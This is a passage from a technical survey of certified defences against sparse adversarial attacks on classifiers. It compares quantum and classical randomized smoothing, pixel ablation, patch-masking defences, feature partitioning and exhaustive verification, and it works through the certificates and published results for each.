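Monte Carlo sampling, the usual alternative, estimates the vote from n random copies with a standard error of

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n).

Halving the error of Monte Carlo sampling takes four times as many copies. At a given p_A, that error doesn't depend on the number of attackable features or the dimension of the data. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that classical smoothing is likely to get worse as the dimension grows, while their quantum method would not. Their point about classical smoothing holds for enumeration but not for this sampling error.

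The closer p_A is to the threshold, the more copies are needed. In the running example, with a flip probability of 0.3 and p_A = 0.95, certifying against three flips requires a vote share above 0.906, which a few hundred copies can usually establish at 99.9% confidence. Certifying against four flips requires a share above 0.944, which takes roughly 13,000 copies to establish.

### Reading the vote from an angle

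A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. A register of N qubits can be in a superposition of all 2^N bit strings, with a number called an amplitude for each string. Measuring the register returns one string, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. Quantum amplitude estimation uses this to compute the vote.

1. Load the noisy copies. Assign one qubit to each attackable feature, using the mapping from perturbed inputs to bit strings, and rotate each qubit so that every string's amplitude is the square root of its probability under the noise. Measuring now would return one random noisy copy, which is no better than ordinary sampling.
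2. Mark the copies labelled A. A circuit that computes the base classifier reverses the sign of their amplitudes. Together these copies have probability p_A, which defines an angle θ through sin²θ = p_A.
3. Reflect the state about the original superposition. Marking and reflecting together rotate the state by 2θ. This is the basic step of Grover's search algorithm, published in 1996.
4. Measure the angle. A procedure called phase estimation uses t additional counting qubits to control 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(t−1) repetitions of the rotation, and turns the accumulated angle into a whole number k. The estimated vote is sin²(πk/2^t). Wollschläger and colleagues count 2^t calls to the classifier for one run, or 128 with seven counting qubits.
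5. Round down. With a probability of at least 8/π², or 81%, the reading is one of the two possible values on either side of the true vote. The next value below the reading is then a safe lower bound.

Repeating the rotation is what saves calls. A small difference in θ grows in proportion to the number of repetitions, so the error shrinks as one over the number of calls, instead of one over its square root. With T = 2^t, the error of a single run is at most

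2π√(p_A(1 − p_A))/T + π²/T²,

again with a probability of at least 81%. For T = 128 and a vote of one half, this comes to 0.0245 + 0.0006, or about 0.025. At p_A = 0.95 it is 0.011.

Sahdev and Kumar had already proposed amplitude estimation for Gaussian smoothing. But a finite register can hold only a discretised version of Gaussian noise, and Wollschläger and colleagues point out that a lower bound on the discretised vote may exceed the true one. Independent bit flips don't need this approximation, because two rotations per qubit reproduce their probabilities exactly.

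### What rounding down costs

Rounding can make the quantum method certify fewer flips than the exact vote would. With p_A = 0.95 and seven counting qubits, the nearest possible readings are 0.941 and 0.952. The higher reading rounds down to 0.941, just short of the 0.944 needed for four flips, so the method certifies only three. With an eighth counting qubit, the most likely reading is still 0.952, but it rounds down to 0.947, which is enough to certify four.

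The method never returns a lower bound of exactly 1, even when the vote is unanimous. The best possible bound is cos²(π/2^t), and comparing it with the thresholds for each kind of noise gives the largest budget that any classifier could have certified in these experiments.

| Counting qubits | Calls per run | Best possible bound | Pixel flips (0.3) | Added links (0.3) | Removed words (0.2) | Removed words (0.5) |
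|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.962 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.990 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.998 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.9994 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.99985 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.99996 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

The limit of six added links in the graph test thus comes from the eight counting qubits, the most that Wollschläger and colleagues used there. With an exact vote of 1, the certificate has no limit, and they report that the exact calculation certified some graphs against any number of added links. These graphs already contain a clique, and the base classifier labels them correctly however many links the noise adds.

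In the text test at a removal probability of 0.2, using nine counting qubits instead of eight doubles the calls without raising the limit. With eight counting qubits, removing half the neutral words raises the limit to all ten and may reduce accuracy only slightly, since neutral words carry little sentiment. But one run with nine counting qubits takes 512 calls, as many as computing the vote exactly for a review with nine neutral words.

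### The price of confidence

A lower bound that fails up to 19% of the time is too unreliable for a certificate. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure and take the median reading, which is wrong only if at least half the runs are wrong. They show that 17 ln(1/δ) runs reduce the risk of error to δ. For δ = 0.001, that is 118 runs, or 15,104 calls with seven counting qubits.

That number comes from a loose inequality. Computing the binomial probability directly shows that 21 runs are enough. The choice decides which method is cheaper for a vote near one half:

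| Method | Calls | Error at most | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration of the window | 131,072 | 0 | certain |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 128 | 0.058 | 81% |
| Quantum, one run | 128 | 0.025 | at least 81% |
| Monte Carlo sampling | about 4,300 | 0.025 | 99.9% |
| Quantum, 21 runs | 2,688 | 0.025 | 99.9% |
| Quantum, 118 runs | 15,104 | 0.025 | 99.9% |

Greater precision favours the quantum method. At 99.9% confidence, the two methods perform equally well at roughly 1,600 calls if 21 runs are enough, and at roughly 51,000 with the published number of runs. The quantum method's advantage is clearer for votes close to 1, which large budgets require. If the vote is unanimous, 2,688 quantum calls give a lower bound of 0.9994, while ordinary sampling needs about 11,500 copies for the same bound.

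### What the simulations measured

Wollschläger and colleagues estimate from the slopes of their error curves that if the quantum method needs n calls, sampling needs on the order of n^1.92 in the image test and n^1.78 in the graph test. The theoretical exponent is 2. These exponents describe how fast the errors fall and leave out constant factors. In the image test, the quantum error was still higher than the sampling error over the measured range, so the advantage there is an extrapolation. Rounding down may explain part of the gap.

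The researchers simulated the quantum circuits on an ordinary computer with up to a terabyte of memory. They ran each base classifier on every version of the input and built the marking step from the resulting table, rather than building the classifiers as quantum circuits. Every simulated estimate needed this table, which already gives the exact vote by simple addition, so the method saves no computation, though it is a fair way to check the mathematics.

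On real hardware, the whole classifier would have to run as a reversible quantum circuit more than a hundred times in a row for a single seven-qubit reading, without errors destroying the superposition. Wollschläger and colleagues assume that one quantum call would take about as long as a classical one. Even then, making fewer calls might not save time, because the rotations within a run must happen one after another, whereas a classical computer can process thousands of noisy copies in parallel.

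Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test slightly earlier in *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*. They converted recordings from GunPoint, a standard time-series collection, into ten-bit strings by cutting each recording into windows and coding its values as high or low. Their base classifier was a small quantum neural network, also simulated. With noise concentrated on strings within one flip of the input, they certified more with 20, 50 and 120 quantum iterations than with 50, 100 and 500 classical samples, respectively.

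This shows a saving but hardly tests whether it is quadratic. If it were, 20 iterations would match roughly 400 samples, ignoring constants. The inputs are also tiny. Ten bits have only 1,024 possible values, and in a second test, on three-bit descriptions of iris flowers, sampling needed 144 copies to reach high certified accuracy even though only eight different inputs exist. The simulated GunPoint circuit took about 21 minutes per sample on a server with 128 processor cores.

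Franco and colleagues designed a shallow circuit to produce the noise in this experiment, but they acknowledge that it gives strings further from the input more probability than intended. A smoothing certificate depends on the exact noise probabilities, so anyone using the circuit would have to compute the certificate from the distribution it actually produces.

### Approving an input from one noisy copy

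A defender who accepts a weaker guarantee can avoid most of the sampling on an ordinary computer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the full certificate with a quick test called a proxy certificate.

The defender first collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind expected in use and runs the full smoothing certificate on each, then draws one more noisy copy of each input and records the base classifier's score for the predicted label. The proxy approves an input if this score exceeds a threshold. The defender chooses the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves inputs that the full certificate rejects. After that, each new input needs 50 noisy copies to determine the label by vote and one more for the approval.

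The guarantee is that, on average, at most a share α of future inputs are both approved and given a label that the attack has changed. Since the attacker acts before the defender draws the noisy copy, the defender must calibrate to a stricter level than α, which the linear program for smoothing gives. For the 17-pixel window, with a flip probability of 0.3 and α = 5%, this level is 0.92% for two flips and 0.17% for four. The calibration rule adds one imaginary error to the count as a precaution, so even a proxy that made no mistakes would need at least 108 calibration images for two flips and 592 for four.

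On ImageNet, with Gaussian noise and an attack radius of 0.14, the proxy reduced the number of classifier calls per image from 2,000 to 51. With the proxy, 56% of images passed, compared with 70% with the full certificate, and 2.3% of all images passed the proxy but not the full certificate. The defender can also run the full certificate whenever an image fails the proxy. This restores the lost approvals and takes 829 calls per image on average, but the saving shrinks as the radius grows, and at a radius of 0.5 the average is 1,512 calls.

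The proxy falls further short of the full certificate under discrete attacks on text. Zargarbashi and colleagues smoothed a classifier of news articles by deleting random tokens, and calibrated the proxy against an attacker who inserts tokens. For one inserted token, the proxy approved 71% of articles and the full certificate approved 89%. For three, the shares were 24% and 62%, even though the full certificate also covers deletions and substitutions. Part of the gap comes from the stricter level, which for insertions is α multiplied by the deletion probability once for each inserted token.

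The average can hide large differences between kinds of input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the full certificate rejected about 12% of the proxy's approvals for cats and deer at a radius of 0.12, compared with about 4% for ships. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not choose which clean inputs arrive. This is reasonable when the attacker tampers with other people's photographs, but a spammer writes the whole message and could concentrate on the kinds for which the proxy is least reliable. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend proxies for uses that can tolerate some false approvals, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

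They also point to work by Voráček (2024) that reduces sampling while keeping the guarantee for each input. The method stops drawing copies as soon as it has enough to decide whether to certify the input, using confidence bounds that remain valid however often the defender checks them. (Repeatedly checking an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound would make a false certificate too likely.) In the running example, a defender who wants to certify only three flips could stop long before one who wants to certify four.

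## The case for guarding every subset when the attacked features are unknown

To confine the noise, a defender needs to know which features are at risk, but often knows only how many. For instance, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign chooses where it goes. In *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024) give the example of a sensor network in which each sensor supplies one column of a table and the attacker controls one sensor.

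If the list omits even one attacked feature, the confined certificate fails completely. The noise never changes that feature, so no noisy copy of the attacked image matches any noisy copy of the clean one, and the worst-case vote drops from p_A to zero, however large p_A is.

The defender can't repeat the confined proof for every window either. A 16-by-16 image contains about 1.4 × 10^26 different sets of 17 pixels, and confining the noise to each set produces a different smoothed classifier. The defender has to deploy one classifier before knowing which set the attacker will use, so that classifier's vote must change by only a limited amount wherever the r changes fall.

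### Hiding most of the image

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) achieve this by hiding features at random. In each copy of the input, they keep k of the M features and replace the rest with a blank symbol that differs from every real value. They train the base classifier on such copies and take the vote as usual.

If the copy keeps none of the features that the attacker changed, it is identical to the corresponding copy of the clean input, so it receives the same label. An attack on r features can therefore change the vote by at most the probability that the copy keeps at least one of them:

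Δ = 1 − C(M − r, k) / C(M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Label A keeps its majority if p_A − Δ > 1/2. This is the masking bound for appended tokens from the previous case, with 1 − Δ as the share of copies that both inputs can produce. Masking a quarter of the positions left too few shared copies for a majority vote, but hiding almost everything leaves enough.

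A full-size MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose each copy keeps 45 of them and the attacker changes 8. A copy hides the first attacked pixel with probability 739/784, the second with probability 738/783 if the first is hidden, and so on down to 732/777 for the eighth. The product, 0.622, is the probability that the copy hides all 8, so Δ is 0.378 and p_A must exceed 0.878. The base classifier therefore has to recognise the digit from a random 6% of its pixels in about 88% of draws.

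The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.557 for one pixel, 0.711 for four, 0.948 for ten and 0.980 for eleven. For twelve, Δ is more than one half, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough. As Scholten and colleagues note, the parameters of the ablation set this limit, and a better classifier can't raise it. Keeping fewer pixels raises it but lowers accuracy. The table combines Levine and Feizi's MNIST results with the limit that the formula gives for each k. The median certified budget is that of the middle test image, with misclassified images ranked last.

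| Pixels kept, out of 784 | Accuracy | Median certified budget | Largest budget any vote could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

An ordinary network reaches about 99.1% on MNIST, so guarding any 8 pixels of the median image lowers accuracy by only slightly more than two points. The loss is larger on harder images. On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 of 1,024 pixels reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 78.3%, with a median budget of 7 pixels. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels reduced it from 76.2% to 61.0%, with a median budget of 16 pixels.

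Knowing which pixels can be attacked lets a defense keep far more of the image. To certify a prediction on a 16-by-16 image against changes to any 17 pixels, random ablation can keep at most 9 of the 256 pixels in each copy. If the attack is limited to a known 17-pixel window, the defense can add noise only there and leave the other 239 pixels untouched.

Blanks have two advantages over random replacement values. With blanks, Δ doesn't depend on the colour the attacker gives a changed pixel, whereas the replacement noise of Lee and colleagues becomes much less effective as the number of possible values grows. The base classifier can also tell which pixels are genuine. Levine and Feizi compared the two kinds of noise on ImageNet-sized colour images when each copy keeps about a tenth of the values. If all images were equally likely, an ablated copy would carry about 116,000 bits of information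 about the original, and a copy with random replacements about 51,000. The median certified budget on MNIST was 8 pixels with ablation and 4 in Lee and colleagues' experiments. On ImageNet it was 16 pixels with ablation and one colour channel of one pixel with random replacements.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with a method that needs only its outputs. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an unprotected network. The true median lies between the certified 8 pixels and 31.

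### Comparing with the runner-up

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, tighten the ablation bound by noting that every choice of kept features is equally likely, so the vote must be a whole multiple of 1/C(M, k). If a copy keeps two of five features, there are ten possible choices, so a lower bound of 0.72 on the vote can be rounded up to 0.8. With this rounding, they prove that their certified budget for a single label is the largest possible without assuming more about the base classifier.

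For MNIST images the rounding has no practical effect. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, so it changes the vote by less than one part in 10^73. What can matter is that Jia and colleagues, like Bojchevski and colleagues, compare the leading label with the runner-up. An attack can take Δ from the leader and give Δ to the runner-up, so the leader is safe if

p_A − p_B > 2Δ,

where p_B is the runner-up's vote. Against 8 changed pixels, the lead must exceed 0.756. A vote of 0.85 against 0.05 passes, although 0.85 is below the 0.878 that the majority test requires. Levine and Feizi had stated the runner-up test too, but they used the majority test in their experiments.

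In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, the certificates of Jia and colleagues raised the median budget for random ablation from 8 to 10 pixels on MNIST and from 7 to 10 on CIFAR-10. The effect of rounding is far too small to explain these gains, so the runner-up test is the more likely cause, perhaps together with a different choice of k.

Jia and colleagues also certify that a label stays among the k most common labels. On ImageNet, the correct label provably stayed in the top three for 69.2% of test images when the attacker could change any five pixels. Converting a Gaussian certificate to cover the same attack gave 9.0%.

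### A patch that can land anywhere

Random ablation guards against changed pixels scattered anywhere in the image, including many patterns that a sticker can't produce because its pixels are next to each other. A 5-by-5 patch on a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image changes 25 pixels, and random ablation can then keep at most 27 of the 1,024 pixels if Δ is to stay below one half.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, also keep adjacent pixels. Each copy shows one vertical band of the image and hides the rest. If the band is s pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, they overlap in m + s − 1 of the possible band positions. When the band is 4 pixels wide, the patch touches 8 of the 32 bands, so a quarter of the vote is at risk. Each copy still keeps 128 pixels, almost five times as many as random ablation could, with about half as much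 of the vote at risk. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks, where (m + s − 1)² positions overlap the patch, but bands certified more images.

There are only 32 bands (one that runs off the right edge continues on the left), so the defender can classify all of them and count the votes exactly. The certificate has no sampling error and needs no confidence level. A patch can turn at most 8 votes for A into votes for a rival, which reduces A's lead by at most 16. A lead of 16 votes is enough to certify A, or 17 if the rival would win a tie.

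Exact counting also lets the base classifier abstain on a band or vote for several labels. Many bands of an MNIST image are completely black, and forcing the classifier to guess on them gives votes to competing labels without evidence. On validation images, allowing abstentions and multiple votes raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, but counting exactly instead of sampling the bands raised certified accuracy there from 50.4% to 57.4%.

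In the final tests against a 5-by-5-pixel patch, Levine and Feizi's method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. An earlier defence by Chiang and colleagues certified 30.3%, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. On ImageNet, against a 42-by-42-pixel patch, Levine and Feizi's method certified 13.9% of images and correctly classified 44.6% of clean ones.

These scores are low because the patch can move. If its position were fixed, like that of the 17-pixel window, the defender could cover that area in every image before classifying it. The attacker's changes there could not then affect the answer, so one run of the classifier would be enough to certify each prediction. A movable patch has 28 × 28 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and the vote has to withstand a patch at any of them.

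The defender also has to know the shape of the patch. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different rectangles of 24 pixels, and for patch smoothing it ranges from 72.7% to zero. With bands 4 pixels wide, a strip one pixel wide and 24 tall touches only 4 bands, while a strip 24 wide and one tall touches 27. To withstand the wide strip, A would need a lead of 54, which is impossible with only 32 bands.

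### Hiding the patch instead

Later patch defences hide only a small area, so the classifier can use much more of the image. The best known is PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022). *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to German traffic signs. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, it uses 36 masks, each 9 by 9, spaced so that at least one fully covers any 5-by-5 patch.

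To certify a clean image, the defender applies each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all, and requires the correct label A each time. Suppose an image passes and the attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks, say m, covers the patch. With m applied, the label is A whichever second mask the defender adds. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong label, but adding m restores A.

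At test time, the defence first applies each mask alone. If all the labels agree, they must be A, since m is among the masks. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds each mask in turn as a second mask. A differing label passes this test if it never changes. The defence returns a differing label that passes, or the majority label if none does. A wrong label always fails, because adding m changes it to A. If A is in the minority, m's label passes, so the defence returns A whether or not A is the majority label.

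The guarantee requires a classifier that can recognise an image with any two of the masks applied, which is often possible with large photographs. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

Traffic signs are much harder, because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. Saxena and colleagues found that one mask near the border caused about 3% errors in an ordinarily trained network, while one over the centre caused 50% to 59%. With the digits hidden, speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of signs with this network, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. A defender who knew the sticker would be under a particular border mask could have applied that mask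 alone, with about 3% errors.

Training on images with pairs of masks applied, and with extra masks near the centre, raised certified accuracy to 53.5%. In a larger pretrained network, the same training raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%, while clean accuracy under the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The results come from one training run per setting and 2,000 test images. They suggest that much of the original failure came from how the classifier was trained, though two in five signs still have no certificate even with the larger network.

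Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, try to avoid the second round of masks because that round makes the number of runs grow with the square of the number of masks. They arrange the masks so that a fixed number, k, cover each possible patch, and apply each mask once. When the labels disagree and one label has exactly k votes, their rule returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's.

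Lyu and colleagues' theorems establish how many masks cover each patch, but this is not enough to make the voting rule safe. Suppose there are 36 masks and k, the number that cover the patch, is 4. If the patch fools the classifier under all of the other 32, the correct label A gets exactly four votes, so the rule returns A. If it fools the classifier under only 31, A gets five votes and the wrong label gets 31. No label has exactly four votes, so the rule returns the wrong one. PatchCleanser's second round excludes this attack, so the gain they report appears to come with a weaker guarantee.

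Patch size matters for masks too, since a larger patch needs a larger mask. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that one defence's certified accuracy fell steeply as patches grew, in tests with patches up to 96 pixels on a side.

### Noise on a random selection

Hiding a pixel removes all its information from the classifier's input, which is unnecessary if the attacker can change the pixel only slightly. In hierarchical smoothing, Scholten and colleagues select part of the input at random, as in ablation, but add noise to the selected part instead of hiding it. They divide the input into entities, such as image pixels with three colour values each or network members with a list of attributes each. The attacker controls up to r entities, and a second limit caps the total change in their values.

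To make each copy, the defender selects each entity independently with probability p, adds noise only to the selected entities, and marks every entity as selected or not. If the defender leaves out an attacked entity, the copy contains its exact value and a "no noise" marker. A copy of the clean input with that marker would contain a different value there, so the two inputs can produce the same copy only if the defender selects all r attacked entities, which happens with probability p^r.

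Let Δ = 1 − p^r. As with masking, the worst-case classifier first spends Δ of its clean vote on the copies that only the clean input can produce. Among the remaining copies, A has a share of

q = (p_A − Δ) / (1 − Δ).

In these copies every attacked entity has noise, so the ordinary certificate for that noise gives the worst-case vote from q. Multiplying this vote by 1 − Δ gives the worst-case vote over all copies, which must exceed one half. The ordinary certificate can be any existing one for independent noise, including the Gaussian certificate and Bojchevski and colleagues' certificate for bit flips. If the noise hides the selected entities, the condition becomes p_A − Δ > 1/2, as for ablation.

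Suppose the attacker flips one bit of one entity and p is 0.8. Hiding the selected entities requires a clean vote above 0.70. Flipping bits in every entity with probability 0.3 requires a vote above 0.786, as in the window example. The hierarchical scheme, which flips bits only in the selected entities, requires a vote above 0.871, so it can do better only if its copies are easier to classify. They should be, since a fifth of the entities have no noise and the others still carry some information.

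Scholten and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an attacker who could change up to three pixels by a total Euclidean distance of 0.35. One good setting was p = 0.85, which gives Δ = 0.386 for three attacked pixels. Hiding the selected pixels then requires a vote of 0.886, while adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.35 to them requires 0.982. On the Cora-ML citation network, the attacker could delete up to 40 words from the description of one paper, and a good value of p was 0.81. Without smoothing, the models had accuracies of 94% on CIFAR-10 and about 80% on Cora-ML.

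In both tests, adding noise to the whole input gave higher clean accuracy than ablation but certified less. Hierarchical smoothing reached combinations of clean and certified accuracy that neither baseline matched. Its advantage was greatest when the attacker controlled few entities but could change them a lot. Results on the citation network varied by about three percentage points between runs, so small differences between methods there mean little.

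Like ablation, hierarchical smoothing can certify robustness only when the attacker controls few entities, because no vote is large enough unless p^r exceeds one half. The limit is four pixels at p = 0.85 and three papers at p = 0.81. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that the markers make the proof unnecessarily loose when the base classifier ignores them, although training the classifier to use the markers improved the results on the citation network. Their method uses the same p for every entity, but a defender who suspects some entities more than others could select those more often.

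### Dividing the features among many models

Hammoudeh and Lowd do without random copies. Their method, feature partition aggregation, divides the features into T separate groups and trains a small model on each group. The models then vote. Each feature belongs to only one model, so an attacker who changes r features can affect at most r votes. Every changed vote can reduce the leader's margin by two, so the certified budget is

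r = ⌊(votes for A − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋,

with one vote subtracted from the margin first if the runner-up would win a tie. If 60 of 115 models vote for "cat" and 37 for "dog", the margin is 23 and no 11 changed pixels can alter the answer. The certificate is exact, like that of patch smoothing, and takes one run of each model.

Votes for labels outside the top two don't help the leader in this count, so Hammoudeh and Lowd add a run-off in which each model votes for whichever of the top two labels it scores higher. The attacker must make the correct label lose the run-off or push it out of the top two. The run-off raised the median certified budget from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

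They compare the method with random ablation under the tighter certificates of Jia and colleagues. Besides the two image sets, they use house sales from Ames, Iowa, and weather records. A prediced temperature counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true value, and a predicted house price if it is within 15%.

| Data | Features | Median budget, partition | Median budget, ablation | Accuracy, partition | Accuracy, ablation | Accuracy of partition at ablation's median budget |
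|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 | 10 | 62.4% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 10 | 87.2% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 1 | 76.1% | 75.2% | 85.3% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 1 | 65.5% | 67.2% | 84.6% |

A likely reason for these gains is that each model can specialise in the fixed set of pixels it sees, whereas ablation needs one network that can handle any selection. Ablation also loses some certificates to sampling error. The voting arithmetic doesn't explain the gains. On MNIST, 60 models receive about 13 pixels each, and 12 changed pixels can affect at most 20% of the votes, compared with 18% for random ablation that keeps 13 pixels.

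The choice of model also matters for tables. Decision trees usually do well on columns of different kinds, such as dates, floor areas and categories, and Hammoudeh and Lowd's method can use them as submodels without modification. Ablation generally can't use decision trees, so Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it with linear models. Their method still performed better when they restricted it to linear models too.

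Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation with 100,000 copies. The time saved is partly offset by training, which took about ten times as long for 115 models on a single machine.

Accuracy suffers because no model can combine features from different groups, so any information that two columns carry only jointly is lost when they fall in different groups. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd assign pixels to the models in rotation, which gives each model pixels from across the whole image. This improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random division. It made no consistent difference for tables, where column order is arbitrary.

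The guarantee also covers attacks on the training data, which the smoothing certificates do not. A compromised sensor can falsify its column in every training record as well as in the input to be classified. Defences against tampered training records typically assume that the attacker alters only a small share of them, such as 1%, whereas this attacker alters all of them. Under feature partition aggregation, the sensor still influences only one model, and a feature changed in both training and test data counts once towards the attacker's budget. The main version of the proof assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels.

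Any certificate for r arbitrary features also covers a patch of r pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison on CIFAR-10 shows what a defender gains by assuming the patch has a particular shape. The last column covers all eight rectangular shapes that contain 24 pixels.

| Method | Certified accuracy, 5-by-5 patch | Certified accuracy, 24-pixel rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation, original certificate | 28.2% | 29.0% |
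| Random ablation, Jia and colleagues' certificate | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Feature partition with run-off | 41.0% | 41.6% |
| Patch smoothing | 57.7% | 0% to 72.7%, depending on shape |

Assigning pixels to models in rotation improves accuracy but makes the partition method more vulnerable to patches. With the 180 models in this test, neighbouring pixels always go to different models, so a 5-by-5 patch affects 25 of them. A budget that covers this patch would also cover 25 separate one-pixel changes or several smaller stickers, whereas the patch-smoothing certificate covers only a single patch of the stated size.

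## The case for checking discrete changes directly, without noise

When an attacker has only a few possible moves, the defender can try them all on the unmodified classifier. In the window example, an attacker who may flip at most 3 of the 17 pixels can produce 1 + 17 + 136 + 680 = 834 images, counting the original. If the classifier gives all 834 the same label, no attack within the budget works. If not, the defender has found an image that changes the classifier's label. This check doesn't require noise, a vote or a confidence level.

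The check also works on an image that someone may already have attacked. If three or fewer flips cannot change the received image's label, the original has that label too, since it is at most three flips away.

### How far enumeration reaches

If N features can be attacked, each has one alternative value, and the attacker can change at most r of them, the number of inputs to check is C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, r).

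| Attackable features | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 | Budget 5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 154 | 834 | 3,214 | 9,402 | 131,072 |
| 30 | 466 | 4,526 | 31,931 | 174,437 | 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 | 4.1 million | 79 million | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 256 | 32,897 | 2.8 million | 178 million | 9.0 billion | 1.2 × 10^77 |
| 784 | 307,721 | 80 million | 15.7 billion | 2.45 trillion | 10^236 |

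Suppose a small network can label 100,000 images a second. Checking four flips anywhere in a 256-pixel image then takes half an hour, and checking five takes 25 hours. Checking five flips in a full-size MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, takes about 284 days. Three hours per image allows about a billion runs, enough to check every combination of flips among 30 features, or three flips anywhere in a full-size MNIST image. Checking 10,000 images in the same three hours leaves only about 100,000 runs for each, which is also the standard number of noisy copies.

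These counts assume that each feature has only one alternative. If the attacker can set each of the 17 pixels to any of 256 brightness levels, a budget of three allows 11.3 billion images instead of 834. If brightness can vary continuously, the possible images cannot all be listed.

Verifying a black-box classifier requires checking every allowed input, because any unchecked input could have a different label. This is why Lee and colleagues say that verification takes exponentially many predictions even for binary data. With a fixed budget of r changes, the number grows more slowly, roughly as N^r. To check fewer inputs, a verifier has to use the classifier's structure.

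### Exact votes after an attack

Enumeration can also replace the worst-case bound for a smoothed classifier. Noise confined to the window never produces an image outside the perturbation set, so the base classifier's 131,072 outputs determine the vote around the clean image and every attacked one. Wollschläger and colleagues computed all these outputs but used them only to find the vote around the clean image, which they put into the worst-case bound.

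Computing the remaining votes takes little extra work and no further runs of the base classifier. Each version starts with the value 1 if the base classifier labels it A and 0 otherwise. For one pixel, the algorithm pairs the versions that differ only there and replaces each pair of values a and b with 0.7a + 0.3b and 0.3a + 0.7b. It then does the same for each of the other 16 pixels. After about 1.1 million of these replacements, each version's value is the exact vote for A around it.

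The exact votes can certify much more than the bound. Suppose the base classifier answers A as long as no more than 8 of the 17 pixels differ from the clean image. At a flip probability of 0.3, the clean vote is 0.960, and the bound uses this to certify four flips. The exact vote is 0.54 after eight flips and 0.46 after nine, so the smoothed classifier withstands eight. The base classifier also withstands eight, so smoothing gained nothing in this case.

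### Checking many pixels at once

Verifiers for few-pixel attacks check whole ranges of pixel values at once instead of listing images. They let some pixels take any value from black to white and calculate, layer by layer, each neuron's possible range of values. If this proves that the correct label's score stays above all the others, no change to those pixels can alter the answer. For a known window, one such calculation might be enough, and it would cover every shade of grey too.

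When the attacker can choose which pixels to change, the verifier has to cover every possible choice. *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, SPLASH 2023) presents Calzone, a verifier that does this using covering designs. A covering design is a list of pixel blocks such that every set of r pixels lies inside at least one block. For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, but seven blocks of three cover them all: {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7} and {1,3,7}.

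If Calzone can't prove a block safe, it uses another covering design to split the block into smaller ones. If it still can't prove a block of r pixels safe, an exact solver decides whether the block is safe. Larger blocks cover more attacks at once but are harder to prove safe, so Calzone first tests a sample of blocks of each size and picks the sizes that should take the least time.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) allows blocks of different sizes in the same design. Its verifier, CoVerD, was on average up to 5.1 times as fast as Calzone and could handle larger budgets.

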